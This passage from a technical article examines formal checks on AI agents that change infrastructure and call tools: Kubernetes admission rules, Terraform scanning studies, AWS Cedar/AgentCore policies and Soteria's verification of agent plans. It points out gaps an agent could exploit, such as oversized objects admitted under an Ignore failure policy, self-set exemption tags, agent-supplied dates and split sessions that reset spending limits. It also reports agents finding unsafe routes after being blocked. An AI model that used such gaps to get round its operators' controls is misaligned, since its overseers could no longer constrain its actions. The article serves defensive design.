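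Grigorev has since moved the state file to shared storage, and he reviews every plan and runs every command himself. He also turned on deletion protection in Amazon's database service. Unlike `prevent_destroy`, it applies to every deletion request, including those that bypass Terraform, although he points out that anyone with sufficient rights can switch it off first. Every night, a program restores the latest backup into a new database and runs a query on it. A check on a plan could use the result to determine whether a recent backup can be restored, which it couldn't determine from a list of backups.

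### Kubernetes: rules inside the API server

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running applications across many machines, can check changes at its API server, where Grigorev's agent could not have avoided the checks by switching tools. People, agents and Terraform all change a cluster by sending requests to this server. Before the server stores a change, it can evaluate admission policies, which are rules that accept or reject the request. Since 2024, a stable feature called ValidatingAdmissionPolicy has let administrators write these policies in the Common Expression Language (CEL), a small language for conditions.

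A policy that applies to deletions of storage volumes could contain this expression, which must be true for the request to succeed:

```
has(oldObject.metadata.labels) &&
'env' in oldObject.metadata.labels &&
oldObject.metadata.labels['env'] == 'staging'
```

Here `oldObject` is the stored description of the volume. As in the safer Rego rule, a volume without a label stays protected. An expression can also read who sent the request, so a policy can be stricter for an agent's account than for a person's. But an expression cannot search the cluster for other objects, so it cannot enforce a rule that at least one backup must exist, or that two services may not use the same address, unless another program supplies the information.

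The API server evaluates these rules while a request waits, so a slow rule could hold up the whole cluster. CEL has no unlimited loops or recursion, so every expression finishes eventually, but it may still take a long time on a large object. Kubernetes therefore counts the operations in each evaluation and stops it at a limit. One expression may use 1,000,000 cost units, and all the expressions evaluated for one policy binding, the object that puts a policy into force, may together use 10,000,000. According to comments in the Kubernetes source code, these limits correspond to roughly a tenth of a second and one second.

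The budget limits which rules are practical. Testing each of 1,000 list entries once takes thousands of operations, but comparing every entry with every other takes about a million comparisons. Each comparison uses at least one unit of the budget, so such a rule will hit the limit.

If the evaluation runs out of budget, the policy's `failurePolicy` determines what the server does. With the default, `Fail`, the server rejects the request, even if the object is harmless but very large. With `Ignore`, the server admits the request. This makes the check unsound, because an agent can get a forbidden change through, even unintentionally, by submitting a large enough object.

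### IaC-Eval v2: agents and hidden policies

Two experiments from 2026 measured how well language models write infrastructure code that has to pass such checks. In *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, Jouini (2026) used IaC-Eval v2, a revised benchmark of 186 tasks for Amazon's cloud. Each task has a description in English, a reference solution and a Rego policy that tests whether the result matches the description.

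Every configuration went through three stages. `terraform validate` finds errors of syntax and arguments that do not exist. `terraform plan` finds broken references between resources. OPA then evaluates the task's policy on the plan. The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-4o, with the number of tasks that failed at each stage:

| Set-up | Passed all stages | Failed validate | Failed plan | Failed policy |
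|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 41.4% | 76 | 15 | 18 |
| With tools to look up documentation | 70.4% | 27 | 19 | 9 |
| Also up to three retries with error messages | 84.4% | 8 | 7 | 14 |
| Also the policy text in the prompt | 93.0% | 1 | 9 | 3 |

Policy failures rose from 9 to 14 when the model could retry, because more configurations reached the policy check and some of them failed it. The newer GPT-5.4 showed the same pattern. With a single attempt, it passed 62.4% of tasks and failed the policy check on 28, compared with 18 for GPT-4o. As models get better at writing valid Terraform, policy failures will probably make up a larger share of the remaining errors.

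Of the 14 policy failures left after retries, 11 disappeared once the model could read the Rego text, because those policies tested details missing from the task description, such as whether a storage bucket had the label "example" in the code. The other three failures came from defects in the benchmark, including two caused by rules that contradicted themselves.

The finding is a good reason to show agents the rules they must satisfy, since a check outside the agent still works when the agent knows the rules. It may overstate the benefit for real policies, which rarely depend on arbitrary names. An agent that can read the database rule can also see that a staging tag exempts a database from it, so the agent must not be able to set that tag.

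Jouini ran each configuration of the experiment once. Because the tasks involve creating new infrastructure, the results provide little evidence about how agents change systems that already hold data, where a plan can contain deletions. Some policies in the original benchmark rejected correct solutions because the solutions' values were unknown until apply, so Jouini had to repair those policies before running the experiment.

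Khan, Wasif and colleagues (2025) also found that feedback helps. In *Multi-Agent Code-Orchestrated Generation for Reliable Infrastructure-as-Code*, they divided the work among several specialized agents and raised GPT-5's score on the original IaC-Eval from 54.90 to 74.02. Without feedback from trial deployments, the score fell to 56.93.

### IaC-Guard-V: valid code, wrong repair

In *IaC-Guard-V*, Chauhan (2026) tested repairs instead of new code. The study used 50 Terraform files and 20 Kubernetes files, each breaking a different rule, from the test suite of Checkov, a scanner for known security mistakes in configurations. Three models (Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick) tried to repair each file in three ways, for a total of 630 runs.

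A repair counted as verified if Checkov could parse the file, no longer reported the original problem, and reported no new kind of problem. Every Terraform repair was valid code, but with a single attempt only 32% to 50% were verified, depending on the model and the prompt. When the models received Checkov's results and could retry twice, the rates rose to 92% for Opus, 70% for Maverick and 68% for Sonnet.

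In one case, Checkov reported that a server's disks were not encrypted, but Sonnet instead turned off the server's public internet address. The file was valid and the change looked like a sensible security measure, but the disks were still unencrypted. After seeing Checkov's result, Sonnet added the missing encryption setting.

The prompts explain some of the low single-attempt rate. The plain prompt asked the model to fix "the security misconfiguration" without naming it. Yet a more detailed prompt, which named the rule and the affected resource, did worse on Terraform: 32% to 42% of fixes were verified, compared with 44% to 50% for the plain prompt. Chauhan suggests that the detailed prompt led models to overlook the same mistake elsewhere in the file, and that its required JSON format caused errors. On the simpler Kubernetes files, both Claude models succeeded every time with every prompt.

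Including the Kubernetes files, a verified repair by Opus with feedback cost only 4.7 cents and took 15.2 seconds on average. But Checkov both supplied the feedback and graded the repairs, so the 92% measures how often the model's repairs passed Checkov's checks.

### Why passing a scanner is not a proof

A model could pass all three of Chauhan's tests by deleting the faulty resource from the file. The code would still be valid, the original finding would be gone and no new one would appear. If the resource was a database, the next apply would delete it. Chauhan measured how much of each file a repair changed but did not use that measure to reject repairs.

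The study's easiest category, missing encryption settings, has a similar problem. Models with feedback fixed 97% of these, usually by adding one line, but on an existing RDS database that line makes Terraform delete the database and create a new one. The scanner passes the change because it checks only the configuration. The deletion appears in the plan, which also depends on the state. A repair therefore needs both a configuration scan and a plan check, and even together they cover only the mistakes that someone has written a rule for.

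The third test is also flawed because it compares the list of broken rules for the whole file before and after the repair. If one storage bucket already broke a rule, the test would not detect a repair that made a second bucket break the same rule.

A proof would instead have to cover every state from which someone might apply the configuration. In 2016, Rian Shambaugh, Aaron Weiss and Arjun Guha achieved this for one class of errors with a tool called Rehearsal. It analyses configurations for Puppet, a program that sets up machines by installing packages and writing files. Puppet may run steps in any order unless the configuration's author has declared that one depends on another. If a configuration installs a web server and writes a file into the server's directory, the installation must come first because the directory does not exist until then. An author who forgets to declare this dependency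 may never notice if Puppet happens to run the steps in the right order.

Rehearsal proves that a configuration is deterministic, meaning that for any given initial state of the machine's files, every permitted order of steps produces the same result. Shambaugh, Weiss and Guha had to write a formal model of Puppet to do this. The model translates each step into a small program that creates, deletes or tests for files and directories. It treats installing a package as creating all the files in that package, so the tool also needs to know what each package contains.

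Ten steps without declared dependencies can run in 3,628,800 orders. Rehearsal reduces the number it has to check by finding steps that cannot affect each other, such as two that write to unrelated directories. It then uses an SMT solver to look for an initial set of files from which two of the remaining orders lead to different results. If the solver finds none, the configuration is deterministic, and Rehearsal can then check that applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once.

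The guarantee covers files but not steps that run arbitrary shell commands, which can't be translated into the model. A deterministic configuration can also still delete the wrong directory. A comparable proof for Terraform would need a model of what each provider does when it creates, updates or deletes a resource, including side effects such as the loss of backups. The AWS provider alone has more than 1,000 resource types, and they change with new releases. Proofs about access rules are more practical because they don't require a model of how a cloud service behaves.

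## Cedar in Amazon's AgentCore: proving properties of the rules themselves

An access rule is a condition on a request. To prove something about the rule, a solver needs only its text and a description of the requests that can occur, not a model of what the cloud does afterwards. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, designed the open-source rule language Cedar with such proofs in mind, and now also uses it to check agents' tool calls.

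### A gateway between the agent and its tools

AgentCore is AWS's platform for running agents. Agents can reach their tools through its gateway, which uses the Model Context Protocol. With a feature called Policy, the gateway checks each tool call against the operator's Cedar policies before passing it on, and refuses the call unless they allow it. AWS released Policy in preview on 2 December 2025 (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds quality evaluations and policy controls*) and made it generally available in thirteen regions on 3 March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026).

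AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that operators must treat the language model as untrusted, because malicious text in a tool's response can redirect it. Most public information about the service comes from AWS, which sells it. Its announcements give no figures on how many harmful calls the policies have stopped or how many legitimate ones they have refused.

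Every Cedar request has four parts:

| Part | Meaning | In a refund call |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | who is asking | the logged-in user, with details such as a role |
| Action | what they want to do | run the refund tool |
| Resource | what the action applies to | the gateway |
| Context | other facts about the request | the call's arguments, such as the amount, and the current time |

A Cedar policy either permits or forbids the requests that match its conditions. Cedar allows a request if at least one permit policy matches and no forbid policy does. With no policies, it therefore refuses every request, and adding a permit policy can never override a forbid policy. The order of the policies doesn't affect the decision.

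The gateway also applies the policies when an agent requests the list of tools, and leaves out any tool whose calls the policies would always refuse. This probably saves some wasted calls. AWS presents it as removing a whole class of risk, but the protection comes from the check on each call, which would also refuse an agent that had learned the tool's name elsewhere.

### One refund policy, two calls

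This policy is adapted from the preview announcement:

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"process_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"shop")
when {
  principal.hasTag("role") &&
  principal.getTag("role") == "refund-agent" &&
  context.input.amount < 200 };
```

Suppose a call arrives from a user whose role is "refund-agent", with an amount of 150. All the conditions are true and no forbid policy exists, so the gateway runs the refund tool. If the amount is 250, the last condition is false, so no rule permits the call. The gateway then refuses it by default, even though no rule forbids it.

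Adding another permit can reverse that refusal. If a later policy lets supervisors refund up to 5,000, a supervisor's call for 250 will pass. To set a limit that no permit can raise, an operator has to write it as a forbid.

*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) explains that Cedar ignores a policy if it meets an error while evaluating it, such as a reference to an attribute that doesn't exist. If the ignored policy is a forbid, a prohibited call can get through, much as a null can satisfy a CHECK constraint in SQL. Ignoring a permit can only cause a refusal.

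To prevent this, Cedar's validator checks each policy against a schema that describes the possible requests and their data types. AgentCore generates the schema from the tools' descriptions. Disselkoen and colleagues proved that a policy the validator accepts never causes a type error on a request that fits the schema.

The proof doesn't cover arithmetic overflow. Cedar stores whole numbers in 64 bits, so the largest is 9,223,372,036,854,775,807. A rule might forbid a refund when the amount plus a fee exceeds 1,000. If a call gives the largest number as the amount and 1 as the fee, the addition fails and Cedar ignores the rule. Separate limits on the amount and the fee would avoid the addition.

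### Questions about every possible request

So far Cedar has only evaluated single requests. The same policies can also become formulas for an SMT solver, using a toolkit that AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes. Write r for the user's role and a for the amount. Leaving out the parts that stay fixed, the refund policy becomes:

r = "refund-agent" ∧ a < 200

An operator can now ask whether the policy allows any refund that isn't positive. The solver looks for values that satisfy both the formula and a ≤ 0, and finds some, such as a = −500. The bank account in the first section had the same gap. The solver searches all 64-bit numbers, so it finds this gap where tests of ordinary refunds would miss it. Adding the condition a > 0 closes the gap.

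The solver can also check whether a rule never applies or always applies. In one of AWS's examples, a policy permits refunds if the customer's tier is "Gold" and "Platinum", where the writer meant "or". No request can satisfy both conditions, so the policy never permits a refund. Another example permits bulk discounts for quantities of at least 100 or below 100, which covers every order.

Two rules can each make sense and still conflict. Suppose one policy permits refunds under 100 for gold customers, and another forbids refunds under 500 for gold and platinum customers. To test whether the permit has any effect, the solver looks for a request that matches it and escapes the forbid:

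t = "Gold" ∧ a < 100 ∧ ¬((t = "Gold" ∨ t = "Platinum") ∧ a < 500)

Here t is the customer's tier. No values satisfy the formula, so the permit never allows anything. AgentCore runs checks like this when an operator attaches policies to a gateway, and the attachment fails if a check finds such an error. AWS also runs them on policies that a language model has drafted from plain English. The solver can show that the two rules conflict, but the operator has to decide which is wrong.

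### Comparing two versions of the refund policy

Suppose the shop wants supervisors to issue refunds under 200 as well. An engineer edits the last two conditions of the policy and puts a bracket in the wrong place:

```
// Old
principal.getTag("role") == "refund-agent" &&
context.input.amount < 200

// New
(principal.getTag("role") == "refund-agent" ||
 principal.getTag("role") == "supervisor" && context.input.amount < 200)
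```

Cedar evaluates "and" before "or", so the limit now applies only to supervisors. As formulas, the two versions are:

old: r = "refund-agent" ∧ a < 200

new: r = "refund-agent" ∨ (r = "supervisor" ∧ a < 200)

Three of the four obvious test cases give the intended result:

| Role | Amount | Old | New | Intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| refund-agent | 150 | allow | allow | allow |
| supervisor | 150 | refuse | allow | allow |
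| supervisor | 5,000 | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| refund-agent | 5,000 | refuse | allow | refuse |

An engineer who tested only the new role would miss the last row.

To compare the versions, the solver first looks for a request that the old one allowed and the new one refuses (old ∧ ¬new), and finds none. It then looks for a request that only the new one allows (new ∧ ¬old) and finds one, so the new version is labeled "more permissive". AWS's sample reports show only this kind of label for each action. The label wouldn't help here, because the engineer meant to make the policy more permissive. Even a concrete example might not help, since the solver could return the supervisor's refund of 150.

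A better test compares the new version with a requirement. *AutoCedar* (2026), which describes a system that writes Cedar policies with a language model and checks them with the solver, relies on the fact that many requirements can themselves be Cedar policies. Here the requirement is a policy that permits any refund under 200, whoever asks. The new version must not allow anything that this policy refuses, so the solver looks for values that satisfy:

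(r = "refund-agent" ∨ (r = "supervisor" ∧ a < 200)) ∧ a ≥ 200

It returns a counterexample, such as r = "refund-agent" and a = 200. After the engineer moves the bracket so the limit applies to both roles, no values satisfy the formula, which proves that the policy enforces the limit for every role and amount.

Comparisons are just as useful when a change is supposed to make no difference. In AWS's example, a photo-sharing policy lets people view their own photos and everyone's public photos. A developer splits it into two permits and a rule that forbids access to private photos. The comparison shows that the new set is less permissive, because owners can no longer open their own private photos.

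The verdict also depends on the schema. In *Cedar*, Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) replaced a policy covering a group of actions with a separate policy for each action. The two versions were equivalent until the researchers added a new action to the schema as a member of one of the listed actions, because only the original policy covered the new action. A proof of equivalence therefore needs repeating whenever the schema changes, for example when a tool gains a new operation.

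### From Zelkova to Cedar

Amazon first did this kind of analysis on the policies that control access to its own cloud. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) presents Zelkova, a tool that translates AWS access policies into formulas, compares them and looks for misconfigurations. All Things Distributed's *Proving security at scale with automated reasoning* (2019) adds that the formulas cover strings, dates and IP addresses, and that Zelkova alerts customers when their permissions violate good security practice. *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* describes a solver-based method that Amazon also uses in IAM Access Analyzer, a service that summarizes who can reach a resource.

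Neha Rungta, a co-author of the Zelkova and Cedar papers, gave the scale of Amazon's solver use in the title of a 2022 paper, *A Billion SMT Queries a Day*. The figure is Amazon's own, but it shows that solver analysis had long been routine at the company before anyone applied it to agents.

Zelkova had to handle a policy language that already existed. The problem it solves is PSPACE-complete, so every known method can take exponentially longer as policies grow. Cedar's designers could choose what their language would contain, and they left out general loops, side effects, input and output, and any memory that a policy could change. A policy can test whether an item belongs to a set or a user belongs to a group, but it cannot search data arbitrarily. It can add whole numbers but multiply them only by a constant.

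These omissions let a program translate any valid policy directly into a formula. Cutler and colleagues claim that the translation is sound, complete and decidable, and that no earlier authorization language had all three properties. Soundness means that whatever the solver proves is true of the policy. Completeness means that every counterexample is a request that could really occur. Decidability means that the solver can in principle always reach an answer.

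Groups made this difficult because Cedar doesn't allow circular membership. The condition "team A is in team B and team B is in team A" is therefore always false, but a solver that hasn't been given this rule will treat it as possible and report a false counterexample. Adding the rule for all teams can leave the solver without an answer, because solvers can fail on "for all" statements. Cutler and colleagues add the rule only for the users, teams and resources that the policy mentions, which is enough because the policy can't depend on any others.

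Rego can express rules that Cedar cannot, such as ones that count or add up the changes in a Terraform plan. But its rules are harder to analyze, because it is based on a language in which no program can always decide whether two rule sets are equivalent. A Cedar policy cannot add up the prices in a refund call that lists twenty items, so the call has to include the total, and something else has to check that the total is right.

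### Evaluation and analysis times

Cutler and colleagues timed Cedar on a model of file sharing with users, groups, documents and folders. Cedar's median decision time rose from 4.0 microseconds with 5 of each to 5.0 with 50 of each, while Rego's rose from 76 to 676. Averaged over all sizes in three sample applications, Cedar was 42.8 to 80.8 times faster than Rego.

Cedar's makers ran the comparison on examples that depend heavily on nested groups. Cedar has a built-in test for membership in these groups, while the Rego policies had to compute it during evaluation. Cutler and colleagues acknowledge that Rego scales much better if the application computes membership beforehand. All the times exclude network traffic and assume that policies and data are already in memory. They show that evaluating the rules takes almost no time, but they don't measure the delay that AgentCore's gateway adds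 to a tool call.

Analysis takes longer but happens only when policies change. Translating and solving a comparison of two complete policy sets took 75.1 milliseconds on average. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) reports less than 20 milliseconds to generate each query and less than 40 to solve it, using newer tools and a different set of checks. Those checks found likely mistakes in three of eight example applications.

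### Testing the engine against a formal model

A proof about a policy is useful only if the engine at the gateway interprets the policy as the proof assumes. AWS wrote the production engine in 15,693 lines of Rust and a model of it in 1,673 lines of Lean, a programming language that also lets people write proofs a computer can check. Disselkoen and colleagues proved the basic guarantees on the model, including that a matching forbid policy always overrides any permit policy and that the order of the policies doesn't affect the decision.

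Cedar's developers test whether the Rust code matches the model rather than proving it, because tools for verifying Rust couldn't yet handle a program like this. A test generator creates millions of random policies, requests and sets of data, runs them through both the code and the model, and reports any disagreement. To exercise the main logic, it first generates a schema and then builds the other inputs to fit it, since unrelated random inputs would mostly produce errors. The tests run daily, for six hours per property.

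Work on the proofs revealed 4 bugs, and testing revealed another 21. Ten of the 21 came from tests that compare the Rust code with the Lean model. Those ten are the best reason to test, because a proof about the model alone would have missed a mistake in the Rust code. The parser, which reads the text of a policy, has no Lean model, so only tests check it.

In 2024, Cutler and colleagues had proved only by hand that Cedar's analysis tools translate policies into formulas correctly. Torlak's version has Lean proofs for the translation and for five complete analyses, but it assumes the solver's answers are correct. AWS writes that analysis results "exactly match" how policies behave in production. The proofs support that claim for the formal model, but for the production engine it rests on testing.

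*Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) proposes a stricter method that turns each rule into C code with a machine-checked proof that the code matches the rule. Cedar, by contrast, relies on tests to check that its engine matches its model. The stricter method works only for a narrower language than Cedar, and the paper concedes that both methods change what must be trusted but do not remove the need for trust.

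### What a single request leaves out

The refund policy limits the size of each refund but not their total. Cedar would allow fifty-one refunds of 199, even though they add up to 10,149, which exceeds the daily cap of 10,000 from the database example. A program could include the day's total in each request, but it would have to keep that total accurate while other refunds were in progress.

In the summer of 2026, AWS released a partial remedy, Dogwood, a language that extends Cedar with conditions on earlier calls. A Dogwood policy can require a prior approval or limit a running total. The effect of a limit depends on what the policy adds up. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) gives the example of three simultaneous transfers of 2,000 under a cap of 5,000. A policy that adds up completed transfers allows all three because none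 has completed yet, while one that adds up requests refuses the third.

The solver tools don't work on these new conditions, which is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language. The history also covers only one session, and the caller chooses the session's identifier. AWS's *Temporal policies* warns that a new session starts a new count, so two sessions could each refund 6,000 in a day without breaking a limit of 10,000. The total stored in the database includes refunds from every session, because they all update the same row.

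The state that a call would produce is also missing from the request. Like any request check, a Cedar policy could have made the PocketOS deletion depend on a recent backup only if a trusted program had looked up the backups and included them in the request.

In AgentCore, the user's role comes from a signed identity token that the agent cannot change, while everything under `context.input` comes from the tool call that the model wrote. This is safe for a refund's amount, provided the tool pays exactly the amount the policy checked. But one of AWS's sample policies forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date, and it reads that date from `context.input`. An agent that gives a wrong date can get a late refund past this rule. To prevent this, either the refund tool has to look up the date itself, or the policy has to get it from a source the agent doesn't control.

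AWS specifies that the policies apply only to calls that go through the gateway, so they would not have stopped the PocketOS agent's direct request to Railway. An operator can also run the policies in a mode that only logs decisions, which helps find false refusals before enforcement begins but blocks no calls.

### Oracle's reference architecture

Oracle has published a similar design for agents that operate cloud infrastructure. In its example, a user asks an agent to remove unused servers, and the agent proposes to delete several that look idle. A separate component converts each proposed deletion into facts, such as the server's environment and whether an approved change request exists. It then checks these facts against the rules and returns ALLOW or DENY, along with the deciding rule. Before deployment, another component analyses the rules for conflicts, missing cases and rules that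 can never apply.

Both halves have counterparts in Cedar, but Oracle describes a conceptual architecture, not a product. It doesn't specify a rule language or a solver, and it reports no measurements. Oracle defines "formal policy verification" as checking proposed actions against formal rules, which at runtime amounts to evaluation, not proof. It adds that this does not show that the model or the whole agent system is correct.

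The main difference is that Oracle's example needs two facts, the server's environment and the approval status, that the agent's request cannot be trusted to contain. Oracle acknowledges that the result depends on the accuracy of such facts but does not specify how the component obtains them. If the component takes the environment from the agent's plan, an agent that mistakes a production server for a test server will receive permission to delete it.

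## Soteria: proving a plan of tool calls before the first call

A Cedar policy is applied to one tool call at a time, but most tasks take several. Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to move a trip to another day. The agent cancels the old reservation, which is allowed, and then tries to pay for a new one with a voucher, which isn't. The checker correctly blocks the booking, so the customer has no flight even though every call that ran followed the rules. Checking the whole sequence first could have caught the problem before the agent canceled the old reservation.

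### How agents fared after a refusal

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens to a task after a checker blocks one of the agent's actions. It used τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service at an airline and an online shop. The agent talks to a customer played by another language model and calls tools that read and change a database. It completes a task if the database ends up in the expected state. Two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, each attempted 50 airline and 115 retail tasks three times in each of three designs, for a total of 2,970 runs.

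In the first design, the model's tool calls run immediately. In the second, called Triad, the same model plans each step, proposes an action and checks it before it runs. The third, Triad-Safety, adds the company's policy rules to the prompt for the checking step. After a refusal, the model reads the reason and tries again. After three refusals in a row, the system executes the last proposal anyway, which happened in 28 runs.

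The checking step blocked up to 94% of the proposals that broke the policy, with the highest rate for GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks. Few tasks ended safely all the same:

| Model and tasks | Completed, no check | Completed safely, no check | Completed, Triad-Safety | Completed safely, Triad-Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
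| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The 94% is measured per proposal and the table per task, so a single violation that gets through makes the whole task unsafe. Agents sometimes reached the goal by another unsafe route. Recovery after a block ranged from 21% on the simpler tasks to nearly zero on retail tasks, though the lowest figures rest on very few cases. When the checker blocked GPT-OSS-20B for a safety violation, the model still completed the task in 8 of 25 airline cases (32%) and in none of three retail cases.

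Allowing longer conversations hardly helped. In a separate series of retail runs, GPT-OSS-20B completed 3.2% of tasks with a limit of 15 turns and 5.2% with 30, with no further improvement at limits of up to 80. The checking designs used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, which is the "tax" in the paper's title.

Safe completion was close to zero without any checking, and Triad-Safety never lowered it. The study shows only that blocking bad actions did not make two weak agents safe. The checker was also a language model reading a prompt, so the results are weak evidence about a formal checker and no evidence about how a stronger model would respond to one.

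Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) are similarly cautious in their August survey, *Toward Safe LLM Agents*. They reviewed 38 studies and graded the main claims with GRADE, a scale from medicine for how far one can trust a body of evidence. They gave the verifier-tax claim the lowest grade, "Very Low", which means better studies would probably produce substantially different figures. They chose this grade because the claim comes from one study and one narrow benchmark, with no confidence interval on the main numbers. They word the claim as enforcement reducing the rate of safe success, which is not what the table shows.

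### Monitors that check each call against the past

There are also formal checkers for sequences of calls. One is AgentSpec, a small rule language in which each rule names a triggering action, a condition to test and what to do if the test fails. According to Dantas and colleagues, it prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents, with milliseconds of overhead per rule.

Agent-C intervenes earlier, while the model is still writing the call. It translates rules about the order of actions into logic and uses an SMT solver to keep the model from completing a call that would break one, so the model writes a permitted call instead. In its own tests, this raised the share of GPT-5's runs that followed the rules from 83.7% to 100%, and task completion from 66.1% to 70.6%. The survey grades both systems' claims of 100% conformance "Very Low" because each rests on a few closed domains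 and has not been independently replicated.

Both tools compare the next call with what has already happened. They would have refused the voucher in the airline example, but only after the old reservation was gone. They also can't enforce liveness rules, such as a rule that a certain call must eventually follow.

### Contracts and rules over the trace

Soteria, a system from researchers at Princeton University and the data company Snowflake, has the agent write an action plan, which is its proposed sequence of tool calls, including any branches. Before the agent makes its first call, Soteria tries to prove that every path through the plan obeys the rules. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of formal statement that the proof needs.

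The first is a contract for each tool. Its precondition is what the inputs must satisfy, and its postcondition is what the tool guarantees about its output. A payment tool might require a positive amount and a valid payment method, and guarantee a confirmation number.

The second is a set of rules over the trace, the record of all calls so far with their arguments and results. The airline's policy says that an agent must check whether the customer has already flown part of a trip before cancelling it. As a formula:

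∀ c : Cancel-Resv, ∃ c′ : No-Flown such that c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.rid = c.rid ∧ c′.result = true

Here `rid` is the reservation number and ≺ means "came before". In the trace, every cancellation c must come after a call c′ to the No-Flown tool that returned true for the same reservation.

The language can also require that a value came from a particular source, for instance that a refund amount derives from an earlier lookup of the reservation. None of the 98 formulas that He and colleagues publish for their experiments uses this feature, so the results don't test it.

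A language model drafts the contracts and rules from the company's written policy and the tools' documentation. People then go through the policy clause by clause, correct the draft and add what is missing. This took a few hours for each of three benchmarks and produced 24, 33 and 41 rules.

### A cancellation plan that fails

Soteria represents an action plan as a graph whose nodes are states, or stages of the procedure, and whose edges are transitions between them. A transition can make one tool call, and it can have a guard, a condition that must be true before the agent may take that transition. The plan ends in an accepting state if the task is done, or in a halting state if it cannot safely continue.

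Suppose a customer asks to cancel reservation RES123, and the policy allows this only within 24 hours of booking. The planner, a language model, writes the following plan, shown here in simplified notation:

```
LOOKUP:       resv = call(Get-Resv, rid)             -> CHECK_AGE
CHECK_AGE:    hrs = call(Hours-Diff, resv.ts, time)  -> CHECK_RULES
CHECK_RULES:  if hrs <= 24                           -> DO_CANCEL
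              else                                   -> NOT_PERMITTED  (halting)
DO_CANCEL:    res = call(Cancel-Resv, rid, reason)   -> DONE  (accepting)
```

The plan looks sensible but never calls No-Flown. Soteria turns the plan and the rules into verification conditions, formulas that are all true only if the plan is correct. It passes them to Dafny, a program verifier that uses an SMT solver. For each state, the conditions use a formula describing every combination of values the variables could have there. At CHECK_RULES, for example, that formula contains the postconditions of Get-Resv and Hours-Diff, and nothing else about the reservation.

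The first group of conditions concerns contracts. What is known about the state at each call must imply the tool's precondition. For example, if Cancel-Resv requires only a valid reservation number and the plan starts with one, the condition holds.

The next group concerns progress. Every state must be reachable with some combination of values, and the agent must never reach a state with no permitted way out. The guards at CHECK_RULES are hrs ≤ 24 and hrs > 24, which together cover every number. If the second guard had been hrs > 48, Dafny would have found that a booking made 30 hours ago leaves the agent stuck.

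The last group concerns the policy, and here the plan fails. For the proof, Soteria adds bookkeeping variables that do not exist when the plan runs. They include a step counter and a log of the calls to each tool that a rule mentions. Write C for the log of cancellations and F for the log of No-Flown calls, with |C| and |F| for their lengths. At every accepting or halting state, the flown-flight rule becomes:

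for every i with 0 ≤ i < |C|, there is a j with 0 ≤ j < |F| such that F[j].step < C[i].step, F[j].rid = C[i].rid and F[j].result = true

At NOT_PERMITTED, the agent has cancelled nothing, so C is empty and the condition holds because there is no i to check. At DONE, C has one entry and F has none. For i = 0, the condition requires a j with 0 ≤ j < 0, which doesn't exist, so the condition fails. Dafny reports the error at DONE, and Soteria rejects the plan before the agent has touched the reservation.

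### Repair, and a monitor for the rest

Soteria sends the planner a message that names the failed rule, and the planner tries again. The obvious repair is to call No-Flown before CHECK_AGE, but the call alone isn't enough. The rule requires the result to be true, so Dafny would find the case in which it is false and the plan cancels anyway. The plan also needs a guard:

```
CHECK_FLOWN:  ok = call(No-Flown, rid)
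              if ok    -> CHECK_AGE
              else     -> NOT_PERMITTED
```

Every path to DONE now includes a successful check. If the counter starts at zero, No-Flown runs at step 1 and Cancel-Resv at step 3, so the condition holds.

The conditions apply to completed paths, so they can also require one action to follow another. For example, one benchmark rule requires an agent to read a file back after writing it. The proof fails if any path through the plan writes a file and ends without reading it back.

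Long plans are harder to get right, so Soteria keeps a library of sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancellations and refunds. Each sub-plan has its own proof and contract, and a larger plan can use it like a tool. The larger plan's proof relies only on the contracts, so it could miss a violation of a rule that links calls in two different sub-plans unless the rule appears in their contracts. In a test with GPT-5.4-mini on airline tasks, sub-plans cut the median plan from 11 states to 8, and 65 of 68 plans passed verification within eight retries, compared with 38 of 60 without sub-plans.

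If no version of the plan passes in time, Soteria continues with the one that satisfied the most conditions and lists the unproven rules as warnings in the agent's prompt. This is safe only because the last component, a monitor, checks every tool call before it runs. The monitor appends the proposed call to the trace and evaluates the rules on the extended trace. If the agent tries to cancel RES123 too early, the monitor blocks the call and returns an instruction to call No-Flown first. Because the values are already known, this check needs no solver and takes almost no time compared with running the model.

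The monitor is needed even when the proof succeeds, because the language model that carries out the plan can depart from it. Soteria shows this model the plan as a flowchart that shrinks as results arrive. For example, once Hours-Diff returns 26, the cancellation branch disappears. The model doesn't have to follow the flowchart and can call any tool the monitor allows.

A stricter mode permits only the plan's own transitions. He et al. recommend it for high-stakes work, but it also blocks some harmless calls. For example, if the customer asks in passing about a second reservation, the strict mode blocks the lookup because it isn't in the plan.

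### Results on 207 tasks

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and on 43 tasks from Toolathlon, which involve long jobs with files, documents and a terminal. They used four models and compared Soteria with four alternatives. The simplest put the policy in the model's prompt and enforced nothing. NeMo Guardrails used a language model to judge each call. The other two, AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts, checked formal rules at run time. The comparison did not include Agent-C, although it also enforces rules about order and its paper reported gains in conformance and completion.

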